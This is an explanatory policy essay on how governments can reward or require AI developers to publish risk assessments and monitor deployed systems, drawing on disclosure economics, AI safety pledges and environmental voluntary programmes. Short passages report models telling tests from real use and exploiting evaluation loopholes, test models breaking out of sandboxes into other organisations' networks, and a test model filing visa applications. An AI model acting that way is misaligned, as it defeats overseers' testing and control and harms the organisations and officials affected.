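# Government incentives for AI developers to publish risk assessments and monitor their systems, and the limits of voluntary measures

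## What would developers publish and monitor, and why would they hold back?

A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually knows more about its faults than outsiders do, because its staff ran the tests, saw the failures and kept the logs. Governments want some of that knowledge to reach regulators, customers and the public, and they want developers to keep looking for faults once a system is in use. They can reward developers who publish risk assessments and monitor their systems, or require both by law. The rewards on offer or under discussion include protection from lawsuits, lighter supervision, tax relief, public contracts and official recognition. The size of the reward needed depends on how much a developer would lose by being open, which in turn depends on what it would publish and monitor.

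### The documents

In a hypothetical example, a small vendor sells employers a tool that reads and ranks job applicants' CVs. The vendor built the tool on a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text that can read and write), which it rents from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define frontier developers by computing power and revenue.

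A risk assessment is a developer's written account of what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is, and what the developer has done about it. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposes a template for a published assessment. It opens with a summary and a description of the system's intended uses. A table then shows which of nine kinds of risk, including privacy, bias and security, apply to the system and whether the developer has taken measures against each. The template also includes test results and a list of the laws and standards the system meets. The assessor has to consider any use of the system, including uses the developer never intended. For the CV tool, that would include an employer running it on current staff to decide whom to dismiss.

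Risk in this sense combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. Suppose tests show that the tool wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified applicants over fifty because of their age. If 30,000 such applicants pass through it in a year, the vendor should expect about 600 wrongful rejections. Real risks can seldom be calculated this simply. Sherman and Eisenberg concede that without data on actual harms, any risk score depends on the assessor's own weighting of the dangers.

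A model card is a public document describing a model's training data, tests, intended uses, limits and safeguards. The vendor might disclose in its card that the tool was trained on past hiring decisions at retail firms and that nobody has tested it on applications for medical jobs. Sherman and Eisenberg object that model cards have no standard way of setting out risks and that they suit multi-purpose systems poorly, because unintended uses matter most for those systems.

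The frontier developer would also have a safety framework, a standing document that sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. For instance, the company might commit to delaying a release if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. When the company releases a model, it may also publish a transparency report, which summarises the assessments of that model and their results. Readers can compare the two documents to see whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

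Some of this information would go to officials but not the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send details of training runs and model design only to government, but share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts as well as government. Outsiders can also check the documents through an independent audit, which examines whether a developer did what it said or what the law requires.

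### Monitoring, and why tests cannot replace it

Monitoring means watching how a system behaves and how it is used, to find faults and misuse and act on them. Some of this happens inside the company. The frontier developer's staff can watch a model during training and while employees use it, and the vendor can inspect the rankings from a new version of its tool before customers see them.

Monitoring after release draws on information that several companies hold. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort this information into three kinds: where businesses have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. In the CV example, the frontier developer may know how many requests come from recruitment software, the vendor holds the rankings, and only the employer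 knows whom it hired. Customers also expect confidentiality from their suppliers, so the information is not combined by default. If the vendor had instead downloaded a model with public weights (the numbers that make it work) and run it on its own machines, the model's developer would see none of this information.

An incident report is a notice to a public body or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm. If a faulty update ranked every applicant with a career break last, but the vendor noticed before the employer sent any rejections, that near miss would still belong in a report. Kolt and colleagues include near misses because records limited to harm leave out weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone.

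Even thorough testing before release would not make monitoring unnecessary, partly because the harm depends on what customers do with the product. Connecting a system to other software can extend its abilities in ways its developer did not foresee. Some harms appear only in the aggregate. A slightly biased hiring tool does more harm when most employers in a trade use it, because a rejected applicant then meets the same bias at most other employers. Stein and colleagues suggest that monitoring of use could reveal, for example, heavy reliance on a few AI systems for CV screening across companies. Tests have also become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

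Monitoring AI systems after release also has drawbacks. People type personal matters into these systems and expect privacy, and detailed reports of misuse can show others how to do the same.

### Requests, rewards and duties

Governments can press for these practices with increasing force. The weakest measure is a request. A stronger one is a reward, such as a safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions) or an affirmative defence (one that the accused company must raise and prove, such as having followed a recognised standard). Requests and rewards are both voluntary measures, because a developer may decline them without breaking the law. The strongest measure is a mandatory mechanism, meaning a legal duty to assess, publish, monitor or report, backed by a penalty. Governments can also combine these measures. Kolt and colleagues suggest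 putting liability safe harbours inside a regulatory regime, so that companies that report have less to fear from what they disclose.

Governments can make voluntary requests quickly and revise them as officials learn what to ask for. The weakness of these requests is self-selection, because the firms that are already safest tend to join while riskier ones stay out. Stein and colleagues raise a similar concern, that relying on goodwill may bias which companies give governments the most information.

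How much that weakness matters depends on the application's risk tier, the category a law or an analyst assigns it based on the harm it could do. A low-risk application could cause only small harm that is easy to undo. For example, a program that drafts job advertisements might write a clumsy one, which the employer can rewrite. A medium-risk application, such as the CV tool, could seriously damage a person's prospects, money or rights. A high-risk application could kill people or cause irreversible harm on a large scale. Statutes use these terms differently, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk.

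### What openness costs a developer

Leaving conscience aside, a developer will publish an assessment when

B + R > C + K + L

where B is what publication earns from customers, R is any reward from government, C is the cost of the work, K is the advantage that rivals gain from reading it, and L is the expected cost in lawsuits and reputation.

Suppose a proper assessment would cost the CV vendor $150,000 and earn it $60,000 in profit from reassured employers, while sparing applicants $400,000 worth of wrongful rejections. The assessment is worth doing overall, but the vendor receives none of the applicants' gain and would lose $90,000. If its lawyers estimate K and L at another $50,000 combined, it would need a reward of at least $140,000 to go ahead. A tax credit reduces C and a safe harbour reduces L, while a legal duty penalises the vendor for not publishing.

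K covers more than trade secrets. If the vendor published its bias tests, competitors would avoid the expense of designing their own, and their salespeople would learn which weakness to mention. Even usage figures can show a rival which industries nobody serves yet. Kolt and colleagues add that a developer may refuse to disclose first without some assurance that its competitors will follow.

L is the hardest to estimate. An assessment that names a hazard is evidence that the company knew of it, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would ask why the vendor sold the tool anyway. The vendor may therefore be safer not looking for hazards. Kolt and colleagues note that an obligation to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Economists had found the same effect in formal models long before. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of research on how sellers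 reveal quality, Dranove and Jin (2010) give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. This is a problem for careless mandates as much as for voluntary schemes, so a duty to publish findings needs to be paired with a duty to test.

Publication also sets a precedent. A developer with good results this year may decide not to publish them because next year's model could do worse, and customers would notice if the developer then stopped publishing.

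### The argument that silence gives a firm away

However, a well-known result in economics implies that developers should publish without reward or compulsion. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent but may not lie. A box holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to print the true number.

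The same reasoning applies to competing firms. Imagine five vendors whose CV tools are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. If all stay silent, the employer will pay the average, $60,000. The two best vendors therefore gain by publishing proof of their quality. The average among the other three then falls to $40,000, so the $60,000 vendor publishes as well. The average falls again to $30,000, and the $40,000 vendor publishes too. Only the worst vendor has no reason to publish, and the employer can identify it because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Competition speeds it up but is not essential, since the apple seller in Grossman's example is a monopolist.

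Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. Sellers can always reveal everything, and they will if silence would make buyers underrate their product. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they could overrate some products only if they underrated others. Since no product is underrated, none is overrated, and no seller can gain by concealment. On this view the state need only punish lying, and a costly disclosure mandate adds nothing.

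Dranove and Jin observe that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. For example, restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulators required it. The prediction that firms will disclose fully without being required to depends on disclosure being inexpensive, truthful and understood, and on buyers caring about the quality in question. Each of these conditions is harder to meet in AI.

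If proof costs each of the five vendors $25,000, the best two still publish but the other three stay silent. Unravelling stops at the $60,000 vendor because it would keep only $35,000 after paying for proof, but gets $40,000 by staying silent with the two below it. Cost alone is a poor argument for mandatory disclosure, however. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that when cost is the only reason for silence, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worth paying for.

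A greater difficulty is checking whether what developers disclose is true. Anyone can count apples, but a claim that a model is safe is closer to that of Grossman's doctor who calls himself the best in the world, which no patient can check. Grossman's remedy for such cases was a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product visibly fails. A warranty helps when a car breaks down, but it helps much less when the CV tool wrongly rejects an applicant, because the applicant and the employer may never find out. Milgrom's version also assumes that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding information, but an employer cannot tell whether the vendor never tested for age bias or tested for it and hid the result.

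Readers are also less suspicious of silence than they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with 422 people in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie, and a second player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Over 45 rounds the guessers were not sceptical enough of silence, so senders earned more by withholding low numbers. Play moved slowly towards full disclosure only in the group that learned the true number after every round. General statistics on how often senders disclosed did not have that effect. In the version published later, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that senders, on average, correctly predicted how guessers would respond to silence. Employers buy recruitment software rarely and seldom learn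 how good the rejected applicants were, so they are closer to the players who never improved. Long reports do not solve this problem either. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only some of the facts, the seller can report the most flattering ones.

The last condition matters most for public policy. A vendor publishes good results because buyers will pay more for them. Employers will pay for accuracy and reliable service, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument has some force there, especially with large customers that employ their own experts. But if the CV tool is biased, it harms applicants, who don't buy it, and an employer may even prefer not to know about a bias for which a court could hold it responsible. If a frontier model could help someone make a weapon, the potential victims have no part in the sale, and a customer who wants help writing software loses little by ignoring the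 risk to them. Such buyers have no reason to pay less when a developer stays silent about these harms, even if the silence makes them suspicious.

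## What have AI developers done when governments only asked?

Before a government rewards openness, it needs to know how much it can get by asking. Several governments have tried asking since 2023. The companies that signed their pledges gained goodwill and some flattering publicity, but no legal protection, money or contracts, so R in the inequality above was close to zero. Signing still changes a company's position slightly, because a company that promises a report and publishes nothing looks worse than one that never promised, if anyone notices.

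### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). Eight more signed that September and Apple followed in 2024, for a total of sixteen. They promised to have people attack their models to find faults before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to research risks to society, and to work on problems such as climate change. The commitment closest to a published risk assessment was to publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, limits and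 suitable uses.

The first signers' commitments about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model only as capable as GPT-4 had not committed to publishing a report on it. If the vendor of the CV tool had signed, these commitments would not have applied to its product.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

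A zero in this scoring means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could guard its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details might help someone steal them. The scores therefore measure openness better than safety. They also cannot show how much the pledge changed, because the study had no comparison group of companies that never signed, and some of the good behaviour began before the pledge. OpenAI, for instance, published a long safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment without waiting to be asked, in a form that others can verify.

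The British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and Elon Musk's xAI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

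Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit deadline, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. METR counted no frameworks from the other eight signatories. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

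Promises about individual releases were easier to evade because companies decided for themselves what counted as a release or a frontier model. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told the news site TechCrunch that none was required because it was not a frontier model.

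### How much developers publish overall

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 for what they make public about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

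Some of that 18-point fall comes from changes in the index, because the researchers added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall may therefore overstate any change in behaviour. The omissions are more informative. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their flagship models and with what effects. Monitoring after release would reveal this use and its effects, which governments can hardly learn about from anyone but the companies.

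Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, and all five ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no incentive to lead. If that is right, reputation alone produces only a middling level of disclosure. Signing a pledge did not reliably predict a company's score. IBM and xAI had both signed at Seoul but finished at opposite ends of the table.

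The G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, manage them, secure their systems and inform the public. The OECD's analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. Common questions make the answers easier to compare than documents that each company designs for itself. However, the organisations describe their own practices, and 20 is a small number for a framework open to developers worldwide, even in its first year.

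### Washington's requests in 2026

The Trump administration also favored a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government early access to frontier models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that an earlier draft had a much longer review window than the final order. By July officials were negotiating with the companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad.

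On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished a testing framework under the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as pre-release assessments of how well a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may decline to take part. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), in the trade paper Digitimes, reported that the White House had not released the framework, the measures it uses or the start date for testing.

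There may be good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that saw the tests in advance could train a model to pass them, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But secrecy also weakens the scheme's only incentive. If the public cannot tell which companies took part or what their results meant, a company's decision to take part or refuse has little effect on its reputation.

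Pressure grew over the summer because AI models broke into real computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies therefore had more goodwill to win back than in 2023.

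On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known by its heading, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Each company promised four layers of control in the one-page text.

Suppose a model in testing finds a way onto the internet and starts probing a hospital's network. The first layer is the internal controls that should prevent or detect this, along with checks for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In the second, an internal team confirms that the detection works and that somebody repairs the fault. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from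 all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they found.

This design is sensible for monitoring inside a company but weak for informing anyone else, because the reports go only to the board. A company could carry out all four layers faithfully without publishing a risk assessment or sending an incident report to a regulator. The companies were also already taking some of these steps in some form, or had previously promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

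Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Stan (2026) also pointed out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord contained no penalties or timeline. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges, so a general refusal to make promises does not explain why they did not sign this one.

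Trump called the accord "morally binding". The administration announced no mechanism for enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might in principle treat a broken public promise as a deception, but it would first have to show that the promise was definite enough to break. Duball observed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

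The limits of the accord showed within two weeks. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must report and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the task force specified no penalty for failing to comply. Its statement was stronger in tone than the accord, but without a penalty it was not a mandatory mechanism.

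The accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) reports this schedule in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and stresses that the pledges remain voluntary.

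These dates make the accord easier to check. In January a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor and report which ones have no answer. The quality of the work will be much harder to judge. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) found that the schedule has no date for completing an audit and no definition of the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, giving it narrow terms and keeping its findings private. Judging by the response to the Seoul deadline, most of the six companies will probably do what the schedule requires and differ in how they handle what it leaves open.

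France organised a separate pledge that autumn. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts go further than the White House accord, which kept reports inside each company. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out. Microsoft joined the Paris pledge but not the American one, while Google and Meta joined only the American one. With several pledges on offer, a company can choose the one that suits it and still present itself as a participant.

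### Promises that companies later changed

A company can also leave a pledge in place without keeping it. The best-known case is a promise OpenAI made on its own initiative in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* (2024) reported, from unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never supplied the promised share.

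Even a company willing to keep that promise could have done so in ways that disappointed people. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would have covered 20,000 of them. If it owned a million chips three years later, those 20,000 would be 2% of its computing power. The wording also did not settle whether the team should get them early or late in the four years. OpenAI published no accounts of its computing power, so nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise.

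Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it did not have the necessary safeguards ready. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to do this regardless of what other developers did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also promised to disclose more, including a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

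OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though OpenAI promised to announce any such decision.

Both companies gave competition as the reason, the same obstacle that Kolt and colleagues saw to disclosure. A voluntary pledge cannot assure a developer that its rivals will do the same, because any of them may refuse to sign. But publishing burdens a developer far less than pausing does. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and expanded its promise to publish, which suggests that pledges to publish may last longer, although one company's decision is weak evidence. This is somewhat reassuring for a government that mainly wants information, but a risk report is less useful if the company no longer promises to act on what it finds.

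### The case for asking

Defenders of voluntary pledges first cite their speed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, developed the idea for the September accord after a conversation at a state dinner a week before the signing. Congress, meanwhile, had not agreed on AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. Officials can also revise a pledge quickly, as they did when they added dates to the accord two months later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the room needed for innovation, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but noted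 that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Zuckerberg described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to", and a text that rivals can all accept within a week is unlikely to require much of any of them. The accord may also reduce pressure on lawmakers to act. Duball called it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. The signatories themselves allowed for a law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

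The second argument is that pledges spread good practice, and the record supports it better than the first. Safety frameworks spread quickly after the Seoul summit, though the pledge was only partly responsible, since developers also faced other pressures, including the EU's preparation of a code for general-purpose models. Later frameworks are even weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish them. Still, those legislatures could require a document that companies already knew how to produce, which would have been harder in 2023.

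Pledges also give critics a standard to measure companies against. Without the Seoul commitments, the British parliamentarians could not have called Google's late model card a broken promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues could score sixteen companies only because those companies had made pledges. Critics can most easily check a promise that has a date and a visible product, such as a report. They cannot see whether a company guards its weights properly or gives its safety team enough computing power.

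Such criticism also depends on people watching the company. Journalists, researchers and members of parliament follow the few dozen companies, most of them large and famous, that signed these pledges. Hardly anyone would notice if a small vendor of a CV tool published its bias tests late or never ran them. Most of the pledges concern frontier models, so the record provides little evidence of how makers of ordinary hiring, lending or medical software would respond to a request. Those makers also have less reputation at stake.

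## When have rewards for volunteering worked in other industries?

American regulators and trade associations were inviting companies to join voluntary programmes decades before AI developers signed pledges. Much of the evidence comes from the chemical industry. A 1986 law required its plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare companies that joined a programme with those that did not. The results are mixed.

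### When a firm joins

A firm will join a voluntary programme when

R + qM > c + d

where R is the reward (now including any goodwill), c is the cost of the work, and d combines K and L, the costs of disclosure in the earlier inequality. The term qM is new: M is what a threatened rule would cost the firm, and q is how far the firm's joining lowers the chance of that rule. A company might therefore volunteer for a small reward, or none, to keep a more expensive rule away.

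Suppose two vendors sell CV tools. Each would receive a reward worth $200,000 for joining the program and would do $100,000 of work to take part. Joining also lowers the chance of a threatened rule by 30 percentage points, and the rule would cost each vendor $1 million. Joining is therefore worth $200,000 + 0.3 × $1 million = $500,000 to each. The safe vendor expects disclosure to cost it $300,000, so its total cost is $400,000 and it joins. The risky vendor expects disclosure to cost it $800,000 because its tests would reveal a serious age bias. Its total cost would be $900,000, so it stays out.

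This is self-selection, and it makes the programme's members look better than the rest of the industry from the first day, even if membership changes nothing about them. It also makes rewards expensive. To attract the risky vendor, the government would have to raise R above 6, and if it cannot tell the vendors apart, it must offer the same to all of them. In an industry of nine safe vendors and one risky one, the bill would rise from 18 to more than 60, which means spending over $4.2 million extra to bring in one firm.

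A voluntary programme can also attract risky firms. If it asks for a signature and checks nothing, d is close to zero for everyone, so both vendors join. The risky one may value the badge more because it has more need to improve its reputation. The firms that a regulator most needs to hear from therefore tend to stay out of demanding programmes, and the regulator learns little when they join undemanding ones.

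### The threat behind the offer

A q of 0.3 is plausible in an industry with two or three firms. With fifty vendors, one more member might lower the chance of a rule by only 0.01. Joining would then be worth 2.1, and even the safe vendor would stay out. Each vendor would like the others to do enough to prevent the rule while it avoids the expense, which economists call free-riding.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show with a two-firm example that free-riding need not sink a programme. Each firm earns 100 while emitting 10 units of pollution, and cutting emissions costs it the square of the cut. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't manage this voluntarily, it will impose a tax of 4 on every unit. Firms that join share the necessary cut equally. One firm's profit then depends on what both do:

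| | Other firm joins | Other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm joins | 96 | 84 |
| This firm stays out | 100 | 64 |

Each firm earns more by staying out if the other joins, but joining is better than paying the tax if the other stays out. The stable outcome is therefore that exactly one firm joins and makes the whole cut. The regulator gets its 16 units, but at a cost of 16, when two equal cuts would have cost 8 in total. With a tougher target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn only 36, the same as under the tax, so the programme may attract nobody.

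This result depends on pollution adding up across firms, so that one factory can do the cleanup for two. Risk assessments don't add up this way, because a careful vendor's bias tests don't help applicants whose CVs are screened by a careless vendor's tool. Partial membership is therefore a bigger problem in AI than in this model. Small firms may be the most likely to stay out. Dawson and Segerson cite a 1997 European survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements made through trade associations.

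Firms also have to believe the threat of legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who can strike a deal before anyone knows whether a law will pass. With one polluter, there is always a deal that suits both sides, but the size of the cut depends on how likely the law is. Suppose the law would force a cut of 100 tonnes. If it has a 20% chance of passing, the regulator can expect only 20 tonnes without a deal and might settle for 25. If the chance is 80%, the regulator can hold out for more than 80. When legislation is likely enough, the agreed cut can be the best one for society, though the model doesn't guarantee this. With several polluters, free-riding makes a deal less likely.

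Dawson and Segerson report that the prospect of a carbon tax led Germany's energy sector to make a voluntary agreement, and that a threatened tax on packaging did the same in Norway. Polluters can weaken such threats by lobbying to make the law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a case where lobbying partly determines whether the law passes, and finds that the agreement is still more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces.

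A threatened rule has to be worse for firms than the programme it would replace. If the rule demanded the same work and disclosure as the programme, M would be 4 for the safe vendor. With q at 0.3, joining would be worth 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, less than the cost of 4, so the vendor would wait to see whether the rule arrives. Volunteers therefore need some advantage that the rule would deny them, such as freedom to choose their own methods.

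On this reasoning, the White House accord gives developers little incentive to sign. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so a federal law was already unlikely, and signing does little to reduce the chance further. State laws are a more serious threat, but the White House cannot promise to withdraw them.

### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

A programme might instead leave developers free to refuse a safety commitment but penalise those that sign one and break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in a game-theory model of two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Over time,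 the simulated developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

The results depend on the probability of disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers choose caution on their own when that probability is above about 78%. Below about 33%, racing earns the developers more in total than caution. In between, both developers would do better if they were both careful, but each gains by racing. A regulator that punishes all racing helps in this middle range but stifles useful work when the risk is low. The regulator may also not know which range applies, because the risks of a new technology are often unclear until many people use it.

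In the version with pledges, a commitment takes effect only if both developers agree to it. A developer that signs and then skips precautions is slowed down, either by its rival in retaliation or by an outside institution. A developer that declines to sign can race without penalty. At low risk, developers that openly refuse come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats prevail. Refusing gives no advantage there because signers race against any rival that has not signed. This adds to the condition above, since each signer's reward is its rival's restraint, which costs the government nothing.

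Han and colleagues also found that some developers signed and then skipped precautions when penalties were weak, meaning that punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

Pledges would work less well in practice than they do in the model. Developers in the model can always see whether a rival has cheated, which is among the hardest things to establish in AI. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that caused it, which is why racing can be preferable there even when the chance of disaster is as high as 33%. If a disaster also hurt the public, the case for leaving alone developers that refuse to pledge would hold only at much lower risk.

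### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered volunteers little more than praise in its 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995. The EPA wrote to chief executives asking them to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted national releases to fall from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The roughly 1,300 companies that joined accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. They received certificates and a mention in the agency's reports. They did not have to accept targets of their own and could drop out without penalty. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that joining brought no relief from inspections and refusing brought no extra ones.

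The EPA announced that releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early. But it measured the fall from 1988, three years before it sent the first letters, so the total includes reductions the programme could not have caused. Companies that never joined also cut their releases.

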